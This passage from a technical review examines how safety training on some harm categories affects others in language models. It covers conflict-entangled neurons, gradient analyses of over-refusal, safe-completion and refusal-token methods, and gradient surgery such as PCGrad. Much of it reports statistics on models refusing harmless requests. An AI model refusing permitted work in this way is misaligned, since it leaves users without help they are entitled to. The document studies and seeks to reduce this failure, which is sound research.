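Next they raised and lowered the activation of each shared neuron. A neuron is *conflict-entangled* if raising its activation increases one risk and decreases the other. They found 30 to 185 such neurons per case. In the five cases where a defence had increased another risk, restoring these neurons to their original activations reversed 21.5% to 94.8% of the rise in the probability of the risk token. Restoring the same number of neurons that had similar activations and came from the same layers, but had no link to either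 risk, reversed almost none of it.

Meng and colleagues therefore tried a remedy they call Conflict-Aware Freezing. They repeated the defence training but kept the weights attached to conflict-entangled neurons fixed. Scores in the table range from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Model and defence | Other risk | Neurons frozen | Before defence | After defence | After defence with freezing | Added risk offset |
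|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | 52 | 32.1 | 43.6 | 39.6 | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 83 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 41.9 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | 82 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 31.0 | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | 165 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 26.2 | 196.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Stereotype recognition | 82 | 59.0 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 100.0% |

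The 100% in the last row offsets an increase of less than one point, so the absolute effect is small. The 196.4% means that the risk fell below its original level, so freezing must have done more than block the side effect. Each frozen model also had to meet only a minimum standard on its target risk, not match the original defence. If freezing weakened the defence, that alone could reduce its side effects. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful check, like the one in the restoration experiment.

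Seven selected cases can show that this mechanism exists, but not how common it is. They also suggest that the number of conflict-entangled neurons doesn't predict conflict. The largest number, 185, came from a case in which safety training had reduced agreement with stereotypes. The two Llama-3.1-8B cases in the table both have 82 neurons, apparently the same ones, because they involve the same pair of risks in opposite roles and the search uses only the model before the defence. Yet there was a rise of nearly six points in one case and less than one point in the other, so what the defence does to these neurons must matter more than how many there are.

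### Why correlations between models are weak evidence

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that compares finished models without training any. It ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine scores. The privacy score correlated only weakly with the other eight (average absolute correlation 0.13), and six of the eight correlations were not significant. The main exception was safety alignment, at 0.38. Deniz and colleagues conclude that standard safety training is not enough to protect privacy.

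Privacy scores also fell noticeably between successive versions in five of seven model families. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. The lower privacy score could reflect interference, but the two models differ in far more than their safety training.

A correlation close to zero doesn't rule out interference either. Suppose safety training adds $S$ points to a model's safety score and costs it $b$ points of privacy for each point gained. If $D$ is the privacy score the model would have had without that training, its actual privacy score is $P = D - bS$. Across models, the covariance of safety gains and privacy is

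$$\mathrm{Cov}(S, P) = \mathrm{Cov}(S, D) - b\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$$

Developers who invest more in safety training may also remove more personal data from their training text, which makes the first term positive. If $b$ is 0.5 and each extra point of safety tends to come with half a point of privacy from cleaner data, the two terms cancel and the correlation is zero, even though safety training reduces privacy in every model. A negative correlation could also appear without any interference if developers who focus on safety neglect data cleaning.

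The 121 models aren't independent, because many belong to the same families or were trained on another model's outputs. The privacy score averages measures of memorised email addresses, personal details in legal texts, refusals to disclose information and agreement with human judgements. Refusal training could improve one of these without affecting the others, and the average would partly hide the improvement.

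### Opposed behaviours or different topics?

Two objectives might conflict because they concern different topics or because they require opposite behaviour. In the simple refusal classifier described earlier, similar requests conflict only when their policies differ. This favours the second explanation, but the published evidence supports it only partly.

Training a model to be truthful can conflict with training it to refuse, because truthfulness favours giving information and refusal often requires withholding it. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that making a model more truthful weakened its refusals.

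The privacy results from Meng and colleagues allow a closer test because the topic stays the same while the required behaviour changes. A model should refuse requests for private data but judge privacy scenarios much as people do. If behaviour matters more than topic, safety training should improve the refusals more reliably than the judgements. The table shows the change in each risk after safety training, in points. Negative numbers are improvements.

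| Safety defence and model | Answering requests for private data | Departing from human judgements | Revealing email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3.2-1B | −4.7 | +9.1 | −4.2 |
| DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0 | −2.6 | −5.4 |
| DPO, Gemma-2-2B | −0.8 | −1.0 | −15.1 |
| Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.2-1B | −1.6 | +3.7 | +2.6 |
| Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B | −6.9 | +7.3 | +1.6 |
| Safe Unlearning, Gemma-2-2B | **+28.9** | +6.0 | +0.1 |

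Refusals improved in five of six models, while judgements got worse in four. The behaviour explanation predicts this pattern, though the choice of defence seems to matter as much. Gemma is an exception. After training against harmful requests, it answered 31.2% of requests for private data, up from 2.4%. Both policies call for refusal here, so a conflict between the required behaviours can't explain the increase.

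In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) present a larger challenge to the behaviour explanation. They fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 safe answers to privacy questions from BeaverTails, then had a judge model rate responses to requests about privacy, unfair treatment and toxic content. The scores are percentages of appropriate responses before and after training.

| Model | Privacy | Fairness | Toxic content |
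|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74.1 → 82.7 | 66.8 → 36.5 | 67.2 → 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.4 → 78.1 | 62.3 → 52.9 | 53.0 → 40.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 37.6 → 49.0 | 55.0 → 45.1 | 39.8 → 36.7 |

Training on privacy made all three models worse on discrimination and hateful content, even though a refusal is often acceptable in all of these categories. This is unusually direct evidence about harm categories, because a safety policy might cover each of them.

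However, these models had already had safety training, so ordinary forgetting could explain much of the damage. Some of the examples may also have taught the models to answer more readily, because a "safe" answer in BeaverTails need not be a refusal.

Qian and colleagues then added 1,000 fairness examples, which should have repaired the damage if a lack of fairness data had caused it. This raised Qwen2-7B's fairness score by 17.7 points when they trained all the parameters, but lowered it by 11.3 points when they trained only a small set of added weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on both sets of examples, got worse at both fairness and privacy. Poor examples or general forgetting would explain both declines better than a trade-off between the two goals. Training a model only on the fairness examples would help separate these explanations.

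The remedy was to find weights important to both fairness and privacy and set a tiny fraction of them to zero. This improved both scores in all four models, raising Qwen2-7B to 75.0% on fairness and 84.5% on privacy. But the modified Qwen2-7B also used phrases such as "I cannot" more often, so part of the gain could come from refusing more in general. The two goals may not have been in conflict.

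Training can also cause harm by changing what a model detects. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version trained as an assistant. When asked directly, the assistant version agreed with 8.1% of statements linking "black" to negative traits, guilt or weapons, compared with 49.6% for the base model. But when asked to pair such words with "black" or "white", it gave the biased pairing 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the base model. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

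Both tests cover the same topic, and a model could do well on both, so the result can't be explained by different topics or conflicting requirements. Sun and colleagues suggest that the assistant reads the ambiguous words as colours, so its safeguards against racial bias don't activate. In an 8-billion-parameter version, making the internal activity for these words more explicitly about race cut biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Some of the original pairings may reflect colour symbolism rather than racial bias, since biased pairings fell to 38.5% when the prompts used names associated with race.

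This side effect doesn't always occur, either. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that further alignment training of two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, reduced explicit bias and left implicit bias roughly unchanged.

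## Does adding harm categories cause refusals of harmless requests?

Adding harm categories could increase over-refusal, because each new category has its own borderline cases, such as a student's chemistry question that resembles one about explosives. If the categories share a refusal threshold, mistakes in one could also spread to the others. Nearly all the evidence is about the conflict between safety and usefulness, with many harms pooled together, so we can learn little from it about individual categories.

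### When one threshold can't fit two harms

Suppose a model gives every request a harm score from 0 to 1 and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Here are some invented scores:

| Request | Harm score | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry question | **0.6** | Answer |
| Harmful chemistry request | 0.9 | Decline |
| Harmless question about self-harm | 0.2 | Answer |
| Harmful self-harm request | **0.5** | Decline |

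A single threshold below 0.5 blocks both the harmful self-harm request and the harmless chemistry question. One above 0.6 allows both, and one between 0.5 and 0.6 allows the self-harm request but blocks the chemistry question. Separate thresholds of 0.75 for chemistry and 0.35 for self-harm classify all four correctly.

This is also how adding a new category could make a model worse on an old one. A model trained only on chemistry could use a threshold of 0.75 and make no mistakes. If its developers then add self-harm examples, the quickest way to fit them may be for the model to refuse more readily in general, and it would then refuse the harmless chemistry question.

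The model doesn't have to respond this way. Within each topic the scores are in the right order, so it only needs to raise its scores for self-harm or lower them for chemistry. Training can teach this if it includes harmful and harmless examples of both topics, since a model's internal activity usually reveals the topic. But in steering experiments by Joad and colleagues, every refusal direction gave a similar trade-off, which suggests that chat models rely partly on a common control.

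### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Training a model to give a response to one prompt also makes that response more likely for similar prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this to explain over-refusal. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B blocked more than 90% of harmful requests after safety fine-tuning, but also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Early in training, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%.

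*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, from October 2026, examines the gradients behind this effect. For a harmless prompt $x$, it compares the probabilities of a refusal and of a helpful answer:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from harmful prompts paired with refusals. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ be the gradients from training on $x$ with a refusal and with a helpful answer. A small training step on the harmful prompts changes $m$ by

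$$\Delta m \approx \eta \, (g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}}) \cdot \bar g$$

The model therefore moves towards refusing $x$ whenever $\bar g$ has a larger dot product with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than with $g_{\text{answer}}$. This can happen without any gradient conflict. If both dot products are positive, the step makes the helpful answer more likely, but it raises the probability of a refusal by a larger factor. A developer who checks only for negative dot products would miss this shift.

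In three chat models, the study found that a sufficient condition for this drift held for 70% to 84% of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. But the predicted and actual changes in $m$ correlated at only 0.24 to 0.37, so the formula leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### Why refusal gradients look alike

The same study measured whether refusal examples all push the parameters in similar directions. It stacked the gradients of 200 examples into a matrix, found the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ from largest to smallest, and calculated the share of total squared length in the top ten directions:

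$$C = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{10}^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{200}^2}$$

$C$ would be 0.05 if the gradients were spread evenly over 200 directions, and 1 if they all lay within ten. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over five runs.

| Training examples | Concentration | After subtracting the group's average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |
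| Harmless prompts with refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmless prompts with helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The two harmless groups contain the same prompts, so only the responses can explain the difference between 0.57 and 0.29. The two refusal groups contain the same 200 refusals, which the researchers assigned at random to the harmless prompts. The difference between 0.78 and 0.57 must therefore come from the prompts or from how well the refusals fit them.

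Subtracting the average gradient removes what the gradients in a group have in common. This shrinks the gap in concentration between refusing and answering harmless prompts from 0.28 to 0.08. Most of the concentration that refusals cause therefore seems to come from one shared direction, which is what a general push towards refusing would produce.

The gap between harmful and harmless prompts doesn't shrink, so harmful prompts add some structure of their own. However, the harmful prompts may be worded more similarly. The gradients for harmless prompts could also vary more in direction because the refusals don't fit the prompts, as when a refusal written for a request about hacking is paired with a question about cooking.

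The study pools all harmful prompts, so it can't show whether refusals about fraud and weapons share the same main directions. A direct test would be to find the top ten directions for fraud and measure how much of the weapons gradient lies within their span.

### Refusals that ignore the prompt

The common direction may arise partly because refusals are so repetitive. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe instructions from BeaverTails. Half of its replies to the harmful instructions began with the same five words, while the most common opening for the safe ones appeared in only about 1% of replies.

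They then fine-tuned models on a mix of harmful and harmless instructions. Some models learned to answer every harmful instruction with one fixed refusal, some with one fixed sentence unrelated to safety, and some with a safe reply written for that instruction. The models learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast, and within roughly 100 steps reproduced them almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts that were not in the training data. This suggests that models learn a fixed refusal much like any other fixed string.

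Zhang and colleagues also compared gradients for four harmful prompts, using only the output layer. The last column gives the cosine similarity with the fixed refusal's gradient.

| Response to learn | Loss | Gradient length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
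| Reply written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal's gradient is eight times as large as that of the reply written for the prompt, so a few fixed refusals could dominate a mixed batch. But the comparison used only four prompts, and Zhang and colleagues note that it can't separate the effect of a reply's length from that of its fit to the prompt. They also mainly studied whether safety survives later fine-tuning, not whether models over-refuse.

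Still, the result suggests why fixed refusals might cause over-refusal. The model is trained to give the same refusal to every harmful prompt, so it can lower its loss on those prompts by making that refusal more likely for all prompts, and only the harmless examples penalise it for doing so.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing models trained on refusal statements, on reasons why a request is harmful, or on both. The models trained only on reasons refused the fewest harmless requests with 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples, so the type of response matters even when the number of examples is the same.

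### More categories or more refusals?

Adding a harm category usually adds refusals too, so it's easy to confuse the two effects. A simple model separates them. Suppose the training data contain $n_c$ refusals in each category $c$ and $n_0$ harmless examples with answers. Let $f_c(x)$ be how common requests like $x$ are among the examples for category $c$, and $f_0(x)$ how common they are among the harmless ones. A classifier that learned these frequencies exactly would give $x$ the following odds of refusal:

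$$\frac{p(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{p(\text{answer} \mid x)} = \frac{\sum_c n_c \, f_c(x)}{n_0 \, f_0(x)}$$

Suppose a harmless chemistry question resembles weapons requests but no other kind of harm. Adding fraud refusals doesn't change its odds of refusal, because $f_{\text{fraud}}(x)$ is zero. But with ten times as many weapons refusals and the same harmless data, its odds of refusal rise tenfold, so a 10% probability of refusal becomes 53%.

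In this ideal case, a new category causes over-refusal only near its own boundary. Adding a fraud category might make the model refuse harmless banking questions, but not harmless chemistry questions. The common direction in refusal gradients suggests that real models are less precise, so training them to refuse fraud requests could make them refuse harmless chemistry questions too.

Training on a single harm category is enough to cause severe over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model on about 40,000 refusals of political manipulation and no harmless examples, and it then refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for training on harmful prompts alone. Refusals rose from 3.0% to 46.5% on ordinary instructions and from 6.5% to 61.4% on XSTest's safe prompts.

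Training on harmless examples close to the boundary can prevent much of this unnecessary refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues rewrote harmful political requests into harmless ones on the same subject and added about 5,000 of these to the training data. The refusal rate for similar harmless requests in a separate test set fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while the rate for their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. In the formula, such examples raise $f_0(x)$ near the boundary.

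Over-refusal can even fall when training covers many categories. *FalseReject* (2025) introduces a dataset of 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, across 44 safety categories, and reports that training on it reduces unnecessary refusals. However, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) notes that many models still over-refuse on FalseReject. It adds that *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an earlier study of how much safety data a model needs, used no examples designed to prevent over-refusal.

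### What happens as safety data grow

Experiments that increase the amount of safety data have mixed results. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) trained several models with DPO on growing numbers of unsafe prompts and tested them on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look toxic. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable in every model except Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose rate rose sharply after 2,000 training samples and passed 20% near 4,000. That model was also the safest, so its extra refusals may have stopped some harm as well.

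A higher ratio of refusals to other training data could explain such increases in refusals of harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes training a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Its developers increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 while keeping the amount of general data fixed, so general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, though they measured it on only 34 prompts.

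They then tested the ratio directly by keeping 1,539 refusals fixed and varying only the share of general data. Over-refusal on 184 prompts was 9.2% with 10% general data, 5.4% with 30%, 14.1% with 40%, 21.2% with 50% and 9.2% with 60%. These results don't support a simple ratio effect. The differences may be mostly noise, since each figure comes from one training run. General data may also help little because $f_0(x)$ needs to be high near the boundary, and ordinary questions are far from it.

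*SafeCoT* (2025) varied the amount of training data while keeping one general query for each unsafe sample. It trained a model that reads images and text on between 100 and 2,030 unsafe samples, and the versions trained on fewer samples accepted more harmless requests. The number of examples can therefore affect refusals even when the ratio stays the same, at least in this type of model.

Giving refusals less weight in training can also reduce their influence without changing the categories. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* halved the weight of harmful examples when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model answered slightly more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset (68.6%, up from 66.0%), but its safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 96% to 86%.

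The choice of harmless examples had a much larger effect. Before any of this fine-tuning, the model answered only 26.5% of the same OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 harmful prompts, 200 everyday prompts and 100 harmless prompts that looked risky raised this to 66.0%. Half of those 100 prompts came from other parts of OR-Bench, which probably helped. But the model also improved from 76.0% to 92.3% on OKTest, which supplied no training data.

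None of these experiments varies the number of categories while holding the number of refusals fixed, and no published study appears to do so. A suitable experiment would train four models with the same harmless examples:

| | One harm category | Ten harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 refusals** | 1,000 about weapons | 100 about each harm |
| **10,000 refusals** | 10,000 about weapons | 1,000 about each harm |

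Comparing the models in a row would show the effect of adding categories, and comparing those in a column would show the effect of adding refusal examples. Developers who add nine categories with 1,000 refusal examples each change both at once, moving from the top left to the bottom right. The test should also report over-refusal by topic. If extra fraud examples made the model refuse harmless chemistry questions, that would be evidence of a tendency to refuse that is shared across topics. If they affected only harmless banking questions, the boundaries between harmful and harmless requests would be mostly separate for each topic.

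### Policies that call for different responses

No threshold helps when the right response is neither a full answer nor a refusal. For example, a policy might require a model to support someone who mentions self-harm and give partial help with a *dual-use* question (one with both legitimate and harmful uses), but refuse a request for stolen card numbers.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues described in August 2025, teaches a model to choose among three kinds of response. It can answer in full, give general information without usable details, or decline while explaining why and suggesting alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward mentioned earlier, the product of helpfulness and safety:

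$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the category's policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals.

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question about igniting fireworks. Full instructions might score 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 1.0 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, which also gives 0.1. General safety guidance might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Refusing a harmless question also gets a low reward, because a refusal is no safer than a full answer and far less helpful.

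To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training the same. Each version gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An automatic grader judged whether each response was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

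The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones, where the model now offered warnings or alternatives. The two versions were equally safe on a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. The safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness there.

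The results also varied by category:

| Category | Share of prompts | Main change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit activity | 67.1% | Better on dual-use prompts, slightly worse on malicious ones |
| Hate | 13.7% | Better on malicious prompts |
| Sensitive information | 9.8% | Similar or better |
| Erotic content | 9.4% | Similar or better |

Helpfulness rose in all four categories. The safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious illicit requests, but this may be less serious than it looks because its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's more helpful in 30%.

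These results are good evidence that changing the response can ease the conflict between safety and usefulness. They are weaker evidence about conflict between harms, because the training method changed for every category at once. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information, which could explain some of the gain in helpfulness. Results for self-harm were not reported, so we don't know whether the method produces good supportive replies.

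### Separate thresholds in one model

Researchers proposed another approach in 2024, called *refusal tokens*. During fine-tuning, a special token comes before each refusal, so the model learns to produce the token when it is about to refuse, and to refuse once the token is there. Developers can read the token's probability for a new request and set the threshold above which the model refuses. They can change this threshold without retraining.

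With a different token for each kind of refusal, each category can have its own threshold. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability of the token for category $c$ and $t_c$ is its threshold, the model refuses when

$$p_c(x) > t_c \quad \text{for at least one } c$$

If the scores in the chemistry and self-harm example were token probabilities, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.35 would solve the problem.

The method can fail to refuse a request that involves two kinds of harm, because the refusal tokens compete for probability. For a request that involves both fraud and privacy, the model might assign each token a probability of 0.4. With thresholds of 0.5, it would answer, even though the total probability of a refusal token is 0.8. Each new threshold also gives a harmless request another chance to be refused. If a model gives harmless and harmful chemistry requests the same scores, no threshold can separate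 them.

Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026), steered a version of Llama 3 8B along the separate category directions that refusal tokens produce. For each request, a small probe determined whether to push the model towards or away from refusal. This reduced refusals of harmless prompts and increased refusals of harmful ones. The method also worked on other models with the same architecture without further training.

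This is a better trade-off than Joad and colleagues found, but the improvement may come mostly from the probe, which can push harmless and harmful requests in opposite directions. Testing the same probe with a single general refusal direction would show how much the separate categories contribute.

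## Can gradient surgery remove the conflict?

*Gradient surgery* changes conflicting gradients before combining them, so that the objectives oppose each other less. It has helped models keep more of their usefulness during safety training. On translation and image tasks, however, a well-chosen weighted sum of the losses works just as well, and most of the safety studies below don't test one. These studies also examine conflict between safety as a whole and some other goal, so they are only indirect evidence about conflict between two harms.

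### How PCGrad works

The best-known method is PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The name stands for "projecting conflicting gradients". Each training step works like this:

1. Compute each task's gradient separately.
2. Take task $i$ and go through the other tasks in random order. Whenever its gradient has a negative dot product with $g_j$, subtract the part that lies along $g_j$:

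$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

3. Do the same for every other task, always comparing with the original versions of the other gradients.
4. Average the results and pass them to the usual optimiser.

After the subtraction, $g_i$ is at right angles to $g_j$, so a small step along it no longer changes the loss on task $j$. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

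Consider the earlier pair in which one gradient was three times as long as the other, $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1.8, 2.4)$. Their dot product is −1.8, so PCGrad changes both:

$$g_1' = (1, 0) + \tfrac{1.8}{9}(-1.8, 2.4) = (0.64, 0.48)$$

$$g_2' = (-1.8, 2.4) + 1.8\,(1, 0) = (0, 2.4)$$

The average of the two projected gradients is (0.32, 1.44). By the first-order formula, a step along this average lowers loss 1 by 0.32η, whereas the plain average raised it by 0.4η. Loss 2 falls by 2.88η instead of 3.6η. The sum of the two losses falls by 3.2η either way, so PCGrad has only moved some of the progress from task 2 to task 1.

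When two conflicting gradients are equally long, PCGrad doesn't change the direction of the step. It only multiplies the plain average of the gradients by $1 - \cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between them. For the equal-length pair with a cosine of −0.6, this makes the step 1.6 times as long, which a higher learning rate would also do.

With two tasks, PCGrad's update never raises either loss, to first order. With three or more, it can raise a loss, because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Yu and colleagues also prove that, with two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the combined loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed and the update is zero.

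A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the combined loss more than an ordinary step does. The conflict must be strong, the curvature high, and the step so large that, by the second-order formula, an ordinary step would not lower the combined loss. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also help when they don't hold. But the theorem doesn't show that PCGrad beats ordinary training with a well-chosen step size.

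### Three other ways to combine gradients

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector it can make by averaging the gradients with non-negative weights:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If this vector isn't zero, a small step along it lowers every loss. If it is zero, no small step can improve all the tasks at once, and MGDA stops at what is called a *Pareto stationary* point. This may be a poor place to stop, because if two of 14 harm categories had exactly opposite gradients, MGDA would stop training on all 14, however much the model still had to learn about the other 12.

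Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed CAGrad, which stays closer to the average gradient $g_0$. It chooses the update $d$ that does the most for the task that gains least, within a limited distance of $g_0$:

$$\max_d \min_i \; g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent, and a very large $c$ gives the same direction as MGDA. If $c$ is below 1 and the step size is small enough, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary training does. Liu and colleagues note that MGDA and PCGrad lack this guarantee and could end at any of many trade-offs between the tasks. But CAGrad doesn't guarantee that every task improves at every step. In the worked example, loss 1 still rises if $c$ is below about 0.32.

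*Gradient Vaccine* generalises PCGrad's projection, as Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) explain in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. PCGrad turns a conflicting gradient until its cosine with the other gradient is 0, while Gradient Vaccine can aim for any target $\tau$. Reaching the target means adding the right multiple of $g_j$:

$$g_i' = g_i + \frac{\|g_i\|}{\|g_j\|}\left(\frac{\tau\sqrt{1-\cos^2\phi_{ij}}}{\sqrt{1-\tau^2}} - \cos\phi_{ij}\right) g_j$$

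With $\tau = 0$, this is PCGrad's formula. With two tasks and a positive target, both losses fall as long as neither gradient is rotated by more than 90 degrees. Beyond that, a descent step using only a task's altered gradient would raise that task's own loss.

The table below shows what each method does with the same two gradients. The last column gives the weights on $g_1$ and $g_2$ that reproduce the method's update.

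| Method | Update | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 | Equivalent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.40, 1.20) | **+0.40η** | −3.60η | 0.50, 0.50 |
| PCGrad | (0.32, 1.44) | −0.32η | −2.88η | 1.40, 0.60 |
| MGDA | (0.42, 0.49) | −0.42η | −0.42η | 0.79, 0.21 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.23, 1.20) | −0.23η | −2.46η | 1.13, 0.50 |
| Gradient Vaccine, $\tau = 0.2$ | (0.52, 1.51) | −0.52η | −2.68η | 1.64, 0.63 |

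All four methods need a separate gradient for each of the $K$ objectives, which usually takes $K$ backward passes instead of one. Storing the gradients also takes $K$ times the memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers, one full gradient takes 16 gigabytes and 14 take 224 gigabytes, although training only a small set of added weights avoids most of this memory use.

For $K$ categories, PCGrad and Gradient Vaccine compare up to $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of gradients, which is 182 for 14 categories. MGDA and CAGrad solve a small optimisation problem with $K$ unknowns. Liu and colleagues suggest reducing CAGrad's computation by calculating separate gradients for only a random subset of tasks at each step, which keeps the convergence guarantee.

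### Would better weights do the same job?

Each update in the table is a weighted sum of the two gradients. At this step, any fixed weighting that gives task 1 between 1.8 and 5 times the weight of task 2 would also improve both tasks. Surgery therefore has a clear advantage only if the best weights change during training or are hard to find.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this on translation from English into French and Chinese, using networks small enough that the languages would compete for capacity. For the weighted sum, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine sampling ratios and six learning rates. PCGrad, MGDA and the other special methods they tried all gave trade-offs that some fixed sampling ratio could match. In most runs, the weights these methods implied hardly changed during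 training.

Surgery did worse with French and Romanian. Romanian had only 610,000 sentence pairs, compared with 41 million for French. Weighting the two languages at a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both, while the special methods kept the weights nearly equal and generalised much less well.

Gradient surgery was also a poor use of computing power. Computing separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. For roughly the same slowdown, Xin and colleagues could train a network with four times as many layers, which improved the entire trade-off between French and Chinese.

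Kurin and colleagues went further and defended the unweighted sum. They compared it with PCGrad, MGDA and other methods on three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, using standard protections against overfitting such as a penalty on large weights, and no method consistently beat it. Yu and colleagues had reported that PCGrad improved success on robot tasks by more than 30 percentage points, but that advantage disappeared when Kurin and colleagues stabilised ordinary training, partly by changing how they normalised rewards.

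The slowdown from gradient surgery varied widely. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum on CelebA's 40 tasks but only 30% slower on Cityscapes, a two-task dataset of street scenes. On 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average success was slightly but not significantly higher than the plain sum's, and a run took more than a week instead of about 15 hours.

Kurin and colleagues suspect that gradient surgery often helps by preventing overfitting rather than by resolving conflict. When they removed the usual protections against overfitting on CelebA, models trained on the plain sum of the losses overfitted sooner than those trained with the special methods, but stopping their training early was enough to match them. They also prove that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses at every step, partly at random if there are more than two tasks.

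Poor tuning could explain many of the gains first reported. Xin and colleagues found that the choice among a coarse set of learning rates affected translation results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. On CelebA, published error rates ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for a weighted sum and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad, so each method's results varied far more between papers than the two methods' ranges differed. Because PCGrad can act like a higher learning rate, it could easily beat a baseline whose learning rate was too low.

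On Cityscapes, Kurin and colleagues found equal task weights good enough, but most of the best trade-offs that Xin and colleagues found gave one of the two tasks a weight below 0.2. Safety datasets can be very unequal, so it would be risky to assume that an unweighted sum of the losses is good enough for every harm category.

### Does surgery make conflicts rarer?

Shi and colleagues raised a different objection in *Recon*. They recorded the cosine between task gradients throughout training on four image datasets. PCGrad, CAGrad, MGDA and a fourth method made conflicts only slightly less common than in ordinary joint training, and sometimes more common. This doesn't show that surgery fails, because surgery changes how a conflict affects the current step, and it could succeed at that even if the tasks conflict again at the next step.

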